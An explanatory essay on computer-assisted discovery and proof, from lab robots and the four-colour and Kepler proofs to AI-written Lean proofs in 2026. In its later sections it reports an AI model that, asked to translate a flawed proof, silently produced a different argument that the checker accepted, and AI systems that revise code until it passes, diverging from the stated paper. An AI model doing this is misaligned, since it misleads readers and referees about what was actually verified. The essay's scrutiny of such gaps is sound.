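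They then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of its four new pairs had positive scores, but the best scored only 1.81, compared with 4.75 when the team retested disulfiram with simvastatin, a pair from the first round. When they asked a third time, GPT-4 suggested three pairs, including one from the first round that had scored −2.21.

Itraconazole, an antifungal drug, combined with atenolol, a drug for high blood pressure, had the highest score in the first round, 4.83. GPT-4's reason for choosing the pair was that itraconazole would damage the cancer cells' membranes. The researchers think GPT-4 took this from the drug's action on fungi, where it blocks the production of ergosterol, a component of fungal membranes. Human cells do not make ergosterol, and when asked directly, GPT-4 correctly answered that mammalian cells do not. So the experiment supported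 the pair but could not support GPT-4's reason for choosing it. The team retested other pairs but not this one.

*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a March 2026 review, notes that few studies have compared AI-generated research questions with those of experts. Here, without pairs chosen by experts or at random for comparison, nobody can tell whether three successes out of 12 is good.

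### Genesis, and Eve's return to yeast

Genesis, the group's next robot, is meant to improve a computer model of yeast with thousands of interacting parts. Tiukova and colleagues planned 1,000 tiny computer-controlled vessels for growing yeast, enough to run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. Twelve vessels were working in August 2024. The team still had to finish connecting them to the instrument that measures the chemicals inside the cells and write the software to manage so many experiments. In July 2025, the review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* still described Genesis as under development.

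Hypotheses are plentiful. LGEM+, a program the group wrote for Genesis, had already generated 2,094 possible corrections to a yeast model. LGEM+ was the less accurate of the two models that Bjurström and colleagues used to study the gene YGR067C.

Meanwhile, the group has gone back to yeast with Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), a news article from Chalmers University of Technology, reports that researchers there have updated the robot with language models and automated reasoning. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, a program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical rules, and the researchers combined those rules with chemical measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses. They chose hypotheses about five amino acids to test. The language model did not supply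 the hypotheses, but it designed the experiments and turned them into instructions for the machines.

Some predictions held up, such as that arginine would make caffeine more harmful to yeast. The system also predicted that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to high concentrations of sugar, but lysine protected the cells. In several experiments with formic acid, a control substance had at least as much effect as the amino acid under test, and the researchers did not count these as confirmations, according to a Russian news report, *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026). The system used failed experiments to choose what to test next, and it identified one proposed experiment as a repeat of an earlier one. People still prepared the starting solutions, moved some of the plates between machines and checked the experimental plans for safety.

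## The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Mathematicians proved both with the help of computers, the first in 1976 and the second in 1998. Robots such as Adam could test a claim by experiment, but mathematicians want a proof, a chain of logical steps from agreed assumptions. They normally check a proof by reading it, but nobody could read either of these in full. Mathematicians eventually rewrote both so that a general-purpose program could check every step.

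### Kempe's proof and the error in it

Francis Guthrie posed the four-colour problem in 1852. Appel and Haken, who eventually solved it, point out that he must have had two conditions in mind. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border. If meeting at a point were enough, every slice of a pie would need its own colour.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof of the four-colour theorem. It was wrong, but the correct proof follows its outline. Kempe needed to consider only maps where exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. He supposed that some of these maps need five colours and picked one with as few countries as possible, so four colours are enough for every map with fewer countries. He then tried to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist.

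He first showed that every map contains a country with at most five sides. For a map with N meeting points, E stretches of border and F countries (counting the region outside), Euler's formula says

N − E + F = 2

Three stretches of border end at each meeting point, and each stretch has two ends, so 3N = 2E. Each stretch is a side of two countries, so the average number of sides is 2E/F, which equals 6 − 12/F. Since the average is below six, some country has five sides or fewer.

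Kempe then argued that a smallest counterexample cannot contain such a country. If the country has two or three sides, erasing one of them gives a map with fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. When the side is put back, the country's neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free.

A country with four neighbours takes more work. Suppose the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order. The red neighbour and every country connected to it through red and green countries alone form what is now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green within the chain gives another valid colouring. If the green neighbour is outside the chain, the swap frees red. If it is inside, the chain separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side frees blue.

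For regions with five sides, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, and he missed that the first can disrupt the chain the second depends on. Percy Heawood found this error in 1890, eleven years after publication, and nobody could repair it for most of a century.

### How the 1976 proof works

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, replaced the five-sided country with about 1,500 larger groups of countries, called configurations. Their list had to have two properties:

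- **Unavoidable:** every smallest counterexample contains at least one configuration from the list.
- **Reducible:** no configuration on the list can occur in a smallest counterexample.

A list with both properties proves the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain something that it cannot contain.

To test whether a configuration is reducible, mathematicians look at the ring of countries around it. Robin Wilson, in his history of the problem, gives the example of four five-sided countries that George Birkhoff studied in 1913. Six countries surround this group, and there are 31 essentially different ways to colour them. In 16 of these, the colouring extends directly to the four countries inside, and in the other 15 it extends after some Kempe swaps. So if the rest of the map has a four-colouring, the whole map has one too.

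This test is routine, but the number of colourings grows quickly with the size of the ring. The list included configurations with rings of up to 14 countries, and a ring of 14 has 199,291 colourings. Appel and Haken estimated that checking one of the harder configurations by hand would take one person about five years of full-time work.

To show that a list is unavoidable, they used discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch had developed. Each country with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k, so a five-sided country gets 1, a six-sided one gets 0 and a seven-sided one gets −1. By Euler's formula, the charges on any map add up to 12. Moving charge between countries cannot change the total, so some country always ends up with a positive charge.

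A result from 1904 shows how this helps. Suppose a smallest counterexample has no five-sided country next to another five-sided country or a six-sided one. Move a fifth of a unit of charge from each five-sided country to each of its neighbours, all of which have at least seven sides. The five-sided countries end at zero, and the six-sided ones stay at zero. A seven-sided country starts at −1 and would need six five-sided neighbours to become positive, but two of those would then border each other. An eight-sided country starts at −2 and can gain at most 8/5, and larger countries stay further below zero. No country ends up positive, which contradicts the total of 12. So every smallest counterexample contains either two neighbouring five-sided countries or a five-sided country next to a six-sided one. Neither pair is reducible, so this list does not prove the theorem. Appel and Haken needed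 rules for moving charge that produced a list of only reducible configurations.

### The division of work between people and computers

People decided what form the answer would take before they used any computer. Kempe and Birkhoff had provided the test for reducibility, and Heesch had proposed looking for an unavoidable list of reducible configurations. Heesch also noticed three features that no known reducible configuration had, and Appel and Haken used them as a rule of thumb to avoid testing poor candidates.

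Between 1972 and 1975 the two men repeatedly revised a computer program that applied the discharging rules. They reported that it began to combine the tricks they had given it in ways they had not foreseen and that were often better than their own ideas. But by late 1975 further progress would have meant rewriting the program, so they dropped it and did the discharging by hand.

In the final proof, computers checked reducibility and people checked unavoidability. The two jobs went on together. When Appel and Haken found a part of a map where the rules left positive charge but no reducible configuration was nearby, they changed the rules, which they did about 500 times. The computers tested over 2,000 configurations in about 1,200 hours. If a configuration took too long, Appel and Haken abandoned it and looked for another. Wrongly rejecting a configuration would have wasted time but could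 not have invalidated the proof, which relied only on configurations shown to be reducible.

The hand analysis covered about 10,000 cases and used 487 rules, according to Wilson. The number of configurations depends on the version of the proof. Appel and Haken first announced a set of 1,936, the figure used in Paulson's *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023). In their own account, they put the final number at 1,482. Mathematicians who later simplified the proof counted 1,478.

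### Doubts about both halves

The journal's referees used Appel and Haken's complete notes to check the discharging and an independent program to check reducibility. The two families had already done their own checking. Wilson reports that Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month on 700 pages of the hand analysis and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but about 50 herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken saw this as a sign that the proof was stable, since a faulty configuration could usually be replaced with another.

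An earlier episode shows why people wanted calculations repeated. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven laboratory, showed that the four-colour theorem would follow if one particular configuration passed the standard reducibility test. Heesch recognised it as one his list recorded as passing. Shimamoto asked for the test to be rerun, and after 26 hours the computer showed that the configuration failed. By then rumours of a proof were spreading.

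Public criticism of the 1976 proof concentrated on the computer, but the part checked by hand also caused concern. In *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues accept the use of a computer as perhaps "a necessary evil" but call the hand-checked part "more disturbing". It was extremely complicated, and they knew of nobody who had checked all of it independently. Even Kempe's much shorter proof had contained an error that went uncorrected for eleven years. Paulson writes that people worried about errors in the code while "nobody seemed bothered" about errors in the hand analysis, which is too strong.

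### Does a proof have to be readable?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko took the doubts about the computer further in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He argued that a proof convinces mathematicians, can be written out in a formal language, and is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and confirm it by reason alone. Nobody has surveyed the reducibility calculations. Mathematicians believe the result because they trust computers, and they trust computers because of what they know about physics, engineering and the record of such machines. Tymoczko therefore considered running the program a kind of experiment, and the theorem the first that people knew partly from experience. He thought mathematicians were right to accept it, but that doing so changed what they meant by a proof.

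He illustrated this with a story about Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts to justify some steps with only his word. The other Martians accept these steps because he has always been right. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" plays the same role in a proof as "Simon says", although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

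Several replies appeared the next year. In *Computer Proof* (1980), Paul Teller argued that a proof does not have to be surveyable. Surveying is one way to check a proof, and a computer gives people another. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), replied that the reliance on experience was not new, since anyone who does a long calculation on paper relies on their own record of getting such calculations right. Edward Swart, a mathematician who had worked on the four-colour problem, argued in *The Philosophical Implications of the Four-Color Problem* (1980) that a computer is more reliable than a person for long, routine case-checking.

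The disagreement is partly about whether trust in the checker is part of the proof or part of people's reasons for believing that a proof exists. Teller holds that the theorem rests on logic alone, while people's confidence in it rests partly on evidence. That seems right, and Kempe's case shows that confidence in a proof checked by readers also rests on evidence. But there is still a practical problem, because a faulty program makes the same mistake every time it runs, while different readers tend to make different mistakes.

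Since then mathematicians have accepted proofs too long for anyone to read. Paulson describes a 200-terabyte proof produced by a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all be met at once. He also mentions a 1989 computer search that ruled out a geometric structure called a projective plane of order 10, a result others later confirmed with a SAT solver. Paulson denies that such proofs make mathematics empirical. Large calculations support the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about prime numbers, but no mathematician counts them as a proof.

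### A simpler proof in the 1990s

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to convince themselves that the theorem was true by reading Appel and Haken's proof. They soon gave up. Checking reducibility alone would have meant writing programs and typing in descriptions of 1,478 graphs. Finding their own proof by the same general method seemed easier and more fun, and it took them a year.

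Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, used a list of 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules. Their main gain was in showing that the list is unavoidable. They dealt by hand with the cases where the country left with positive charge has five or six sides, or at least twelve. For seven to eleven sides, they wrote out the argument in about 13,000 lines that a program could read. They conceded that although anyone can check a given line by hand, nobody could really check them all that way. A computer checked the lines in about 20 minutes and reducibility in about three hours.

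They also described what they had done to guard against errors:

- They wrote two independent programs for reducibility and compared intermediate numbers as well as the verdicts.
- The programs used only whole numbers, which ruled out rounding errors.
- Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, wrote his own programs for both computer parts in a different language and ran them on two types of processor. He found no discrepancies.

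Fijavž's programs independently checked the team's programming. But he programmed the conditions from the paper, so a mistake in those conditions could have affected his results too.

The team found a gap of this kind between their text and their code. One step in the written argument requires the reader to look at drawings of the 633 configurations, while the programs read the configurations from a file. If a drawing differed from the file, the text and the programs could each be correct, but for different lists of configurations. The team made the file the official version and had the programs check that it satisfied the condition readers had confirmed from the drawings.

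They wrote that people had to take the rest on faith, since nobody had proved that the compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) or the hardware was correct. They thought a person was far more likely to make a mistake in that much case-checking than an error was to appear in the same way on every machine. They conceded, though, that verifying a program is much harder than checking a mathematical proof of the same length.

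### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, worked on that last difficulty. He points out in *Formal Proof* that running the same code again on the same input cannot reveal the most common cause of computer error, a mistake by the programmer. In 2000 he set out to prove that part of the code from the 1990s was correct. He succeeded, but his proof showed only that the code met a written specification, which could also have been wrong. He therefore formalised the entire proof, both the mathematics and the programs, starting from the work of Robertson and colleagues, and finished in 2005.

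Gonthier used Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs as code and checking them. The user first writes definitions and a formal statement of the theorem in Coq's language, then gives commands called tactics, such as "split this into cases" or "apply that lemma". The tactics build a detailed proof, and a small part of the software called the kernel checks whether each step follows the rules of Coq's logic.

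In Coq, a proof is an object that the kernel can check, much as a programming language checks that a program doesn't use text where it needs a number. A proof that A implies B is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If f is such a function, the kernel accepts f applied to x as a proof of B only if x is a proof of A.

This design limits what people have to trust. The tactics are a large, complicated body of code, and Gonthier added many of his own. He explains in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that tactics can only prepare candidate proofs and submit them to the kernel. A faulty tactic may waste time, but the kernel rejects any invalid proof the tactic produces. Coq also stores the accepted proofs so that other software can recheck them. The check doesn't depend on where a candidate came from, so mathematicians can use the same arrangement for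 proofs written by AI systems.

### Putting the calculations inside the proof

The reducibility calculations were too large to write out as individual logical steps, so Gonthier used computational reflection. A single configuration with a ring of 14 countries involves about 20 million cases, and 137 of the 633 configurations have rings of that size. Coq's language includes a small programming language, and its logic treats an expression and its computed value as the same thing. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, Coq computes 2 + 2 and checks that both sides are 4.

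Gonthier applied this on a large scale in three steps:

1. He wrote a program in Coq that takes a configuration and returns "true" if it finds the configuration reducible.
2. He proved a lemma saying that, for every configuration, if the program returns "true" then the configuration really is reducible in the mathematical sense.
3. For each of the 633 configurations, he had Coq run the program and apply the lemma.

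Because of the lemma, readers do not have to check separately whether the programmer made a mistake. If the program could return "true" for a configuration that is not reducible, the lemma would be false and Coq would not have accepted its proof. Gonthier could therefore use more sophisticated algorithms than Robertson and colleagues, who had kept their code simple so that others could review it. The drawback was that Coq ran slowly, taking an hour on one large configuration and three days on the whole proof.

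| Proof | Configurations | Discharging rules | Check on reducibility | Check on unavoidability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,482 | 487 | Purpose-written programs | By hand |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1990s | 633 | 32 | Purpose-written programs | Partly by hand, partly by program |
| Gonthier, 2005 | 633 | 32 | Program proved correct in Coq | Coq |

The code took a few months of part-time work, but the geometry took years. Mathematicians usually look at a picture to settle facts about cutting a map in two or gluing two pieces together, but Coq requires a proof of each one. Robertson and colleagues had left out the proof of one such fact, calling it a "folklore" theorem that was straightforward but lengthy to prove. Gonthier found a simpler check that did not need that theorem.

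### The lines that people still have to read

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that this statement expresses the four-colour theorem as people understand it. If Gonthier had accidentally defined "map" so that no maps existed, every claim about all maps would have been true, and the kernel would have accepted a theorem that showed nothing about actual maps.

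So a person has to read the statement and every definition on which it depends. The statement itself takes two lines and says that any simple map is colourable with four colours. Behind it are definitions such as these:

- A map is a set of regions of the plane that do not overlap, and it is simple if each region is open and in one piece.
- A corner is a point that belongs to the closures of at least three regions, where a region's closure is the region together with its border.
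- Two regions are adjacent if their closures share a point that is not a corner.

These definitions include the two conditions Guthrie left unstated. The pie would be a counterexample if regions that meet only at a corner counted as neighbours, and a map whose regions have up to r separate pieces each can need as many as 6r + 1 colours.

The definitions, including those for the real numbers, take up about 200 of some 60,000 lines. Gonthier wrote in 2005 that people can read the rest "for insight or even entertainment". In *The Four Colour Theorem* (2008), he put the share that needs no review at 99.8%.

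He almost stopped at a version that was much harder to review. The main argument concerns hypermaps, which describe a map without drawing it. A hypermap is a finite set of D points with three functions e, n and f, such that applying f, then n, then e returns every point to itself. Gonthier called a hypermap planar if

E + N + F = D + 2C

where E, N and F count the cycles of the three functions and C is the number of separate parts. He had proved that every planar hypermap without bridges (borders with the same country on both sides) has a four-colouring. To trust that as the four-colour theorem, a reader would have had to work through about 5,000 lines of definitions and be satisfied that "planar" in this sense covers maps on paper. While writing a first draft of his report, Gonthier decided to add a proof that connects hypermaps to ordinary maps. This made the proof longer, but it cut down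 what people have to read.

Readers still have to trust Coq, the compiler that built it, the operating system and the processor. Gonthier argues that none of these are specific to the four-colour theorem, and that people test them constantly on other work. In 1976, by contrast, mathematicians had to trust programs written for this one proof.

### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no packing of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales, then at the University of Michigan, announced a proof in 1998, part of it joint work with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data.

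The strategy resembles that of the four-colour proofs, in that a counterexample would have to contain one of a finite list of local arrangements and computers rule out each. In the later, revised version of the proof, Hales needed to show that every ball in a packing satisfies

Σ f(d) ≤ 12, where f(d) = (2.52 − d)/0.52

The balls have radius 1, and the sum runs over every other ball whose centre is at a distance d of at most 2.52 from the central ball's. A ball that touches the central one counts as 1 and a ball at distance 2.52 counts as 0. In the grocer's stack every ball touches 12 others and the rest are too far away to count, so the sum is 12. A ball that broke the inequality would need at least 13 others within 2.52 of it. Joining the neighbours that are near each other gives a network, and Hales called the networks that a counterexample could produce "tame graphs". There are thousands,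 and a computer has to show for each that no arrangement of balls fits it.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years their chair, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the main text in 2005, and a fuller version appeared elsewhere in 2006.

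The four-colour theorem's computer calculations had been easier to repeat than those in Hales's proof. The theorem's reducibility test is a single, well-defined calculation applied to many configurations, so a referee could write another program for it. Hales's proof used several kinds of calculation, many of them with decimal numbers, where rounding errors can matter.

### Flyspeck

Hales did not want to leave the proof at 99%. Early in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof that a proof assistant could check in full. He expected it to take about 20 years of one person's work. An international team finished in August 2014, after more than eleven years, and Hales, Adams, Bauer and colleagues described the result in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017). They used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and the work had four parts:

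| Part | What it establishes | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The conjecture follows from the other three parts | HOL Light |
| Nonlinear inequalities | Hundreds of bounds on quantities such as angles and volumes | HOL Light |
| Tame graphs | The list of tame graphs is complete | Isabelle |
| Linear programs | No arrangement of balls fits any graph on the list | HOL Light |

Hales rewrote the 1998 proof before the team put it into code, and in 2010 he and his colleagues published a list of corrections to the original. To deal with rounding, the software replaced each decimal number with an interval certain to contain it. Verifying the nonlinear inequalities this way took about 5,000 processor-hours.

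The linear programs show how a proof assistant can use untrusted software. A linear program is a set of linear inequalities, and the team had to show that the inequalities for each tame graph lead to a contradiction. An ordinary solver, outside the proof assistant, searched for multipliers that would make the inequalities add up to something impossible. HOL Light then did the multiplication and addition itself, which is easier than finding the multipliers. A mistake by the solver therefore could not have produced a false theorem.

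As with the four-colour theorem, someone has to read the formal statement. It says that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a ball of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of the packing's centres. The first term is the number that the grocer's density allows, and the second makes room for irregularities near the surface, which matter less and less as r grows. A reader has to see that this expresses Kepler's claim about density and that the code defines a packing correctly, as a set of points at least 2 apart.

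People also have to trust HOL Light's kernel, which is only a few hundred lines long, along with Isabelle, the compilers and the hardware. Flyspeck has a further weak point that Gonthier's proof does not, because no single run of one proof assistant checked everything. The final theorem in HOL Light is that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. The team verified the inequalities in many separate HOL Light runs. They proved in Isabelle that the list is complete, then translated that result by hand into HOL Light's language. A careful reader has to compare the two versions of the completeness result and confirm that the separate runs covered every inequality.

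## AI-written proofs checked by Lean in 2026

Gonthier and Hales needed years to turn existing written proofs into code. In 2026 AI systems began to produce new proofs together with the code to check them, sometimes within days. They wrote the code in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 and that a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), now develops. Like Coq, Lean relies on a small kernel. Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that experts have checked by hand.

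De Moura described the change in a Superinteressante interview, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In April he laughed when somebody asked whether AI would help. A few months later, an AI system did the work in 11 days.

### The announcements and where they stand

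On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or break down after a finite time, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. OpenAI's result is that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, OpenAI's agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and the code.

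De Moura says members of the Lean community ran the Navier–Stokes code through checkers they had built, and that it passed. Mathematicians are still discussing whether the result answers the original question. In October the survey still called it a "proposed resolution".

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers in many areas of mathematics. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, discusses them in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). OpenAI says its models worked for an average of three hours on each result. Every paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author, which Friedman calls highly unusual in mathematics. About 290 of the results came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

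On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published the AI's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can be. The third is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. This is part of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI has given the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before they release it. Nobody else can check it until then. The proof was still private when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* appeared, about two months after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

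The largest claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says in effect that the primes are spread along the number line as evenly as they can be. He also claimed a proof of the generalised version, on which large parts of number theory depend. He released a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no human-readable proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said this was because a machine-written draft came to more than 250,000 pages and would be unreadable.

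Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Alpöge, Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

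The day after the announcement, the Lean FRO said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 20 November, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and at least two years to pass after publication.

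### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Buzzard set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. He starts with whether the formal statement says the same thing as the theorem in the paper. His example is a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

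Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. The statement needs the condition that a, b and c are at least 1.

Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier is more dangerous. If the code had accidentally covered only values of n that are multiples of 4, the kernel would accept a correct proof, but the proof would establish only a case that Fermat proved in the 17th century.

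Gonthier reduced the part of the four-colour proof that people have to read to about 200 lines. Some recent statements are far longer because Mathlib does not yet contain the definitions they need. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions in its statement take up around 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

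He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification, because if the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and no valid proof would exist. But a proof would not rule out a definition that is too broad, since a list with extra entries could still include every simple group.

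The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to check in this respect because Mathlib already contained a statement of it. Sutherland published independent checks of Alpöge's files and confirmed that the proof is of Mathlib's version. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* describes these checks.

Sometimes the Lean code omits the paper's main result entirely. Buzzard estimates that this is true of around 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the work was finished. Still, a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude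 that the kernel has checked the headline claim.

### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

Even if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed how this can happen with a school-level example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the wrong one gives −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write their proof in Lean. It returned a proof that used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the proof they had asked it to translate is still wrong.

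They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code and described two places where they differ. One is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. Let N be the rate of change in one fixed direction, v = (√2 − 1, 1), on a square whose opposite edges join up. Undoing N means finding the function N⁻¹F whose rate of change in that direction is F. The paper and the code limit the size of this function differently:

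Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖G‖ᵣ is the largest size reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r, and C and K are constants that depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of F.

The extra derivative comes from a small difference in method. Both arguments write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Undoing N divides each wave by a multiple of v·k. That multiple can be close to zero, but dividing by it enlarges the wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|. Each derivative of F beyond those the answer needs shrinks the waves by a factor of about 1 + |k|. With four extra derivatives, the paper gets terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, whose sum over all pairs k is finite. The Lean code uses a sum with exponent −4, so it needs five.

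The other mismatch is in a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper limits the effect of pressure using only B, which measures the size of the difference between the two solutions within a region. The Lean bound also contains A, which measures how steeply the difference varies. The paper's inequality limiting B in terms of A does not help remove A, so the paper's bound does not follow from the Lean one. The arguments also differ, because the paper cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, whereas the Lean proof avoids it by using a case that is easier to prove.

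Neither mismatch makes the theorem false. The kernel checked a complete chain of steps from Lean's axioms to the final statement, and the intermediate estimates only have to be strong enough for that chain. A weaker version of Lemma 8.6 can be enough because the functions in the lemma are smooth and so always have a fifth derivative. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

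The written paper therefore needs refereeing like any other. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 elsewhere cannot rely on the Lean code for it. The three retracted papers contained a sign error and came without code. A kernel would catch a sign error that breaks an argument if the code followed the paper line by line.

Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to how AI systems produce such code. The system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, which depends only on whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the system has to find a different argument that Lean will accept. Translating the finished Lean proof back into English would not avoid the problem, because someone would still have to check the translation and compare its reasoning with the paper's.

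They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. The theorem covers all possible texts, so it does not rule out comparing a particular paper with its code. They did this for two passages, though they found it delicate and slow. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to each passage and asked for discrepancies, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. Finding mismatches may therefore be easier than proving that there are none.

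In December, Cole (2026) reported in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that HumanLean flags mismatches in AI-written proofs. A test on nine papers found no errors, while experts were still debating how to fix the problem. Nine papers is a small sample compared with the hundreds that OpenAI released in one day.

### Does the code compile, and what does it assume?

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This is simple to check for ordinary projects, but it was harder when Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and asked him to look at the 13 million lines of code. He put the code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of his computer, because AI-written code could in principle delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile,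 and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

Buzzard did the check himself, but he needed a machine from the company whose work he was checking. Few mathematicians have such a machine, and projects are getting larger. De Moura mentions one collection of Lean code with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. For Alpöge's proof, Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files.

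A proof can compile in Lean and still have gaps. It may contain the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing step, or declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An author who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. So people also check which axioms a proof uses. Mathematicians routinely allow three. The first treats equivalent statements as equal, the second treats equivalent objects as one, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. Sutherland found that Alpöge's proof uses only these three.

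### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's code had no missing steps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust.

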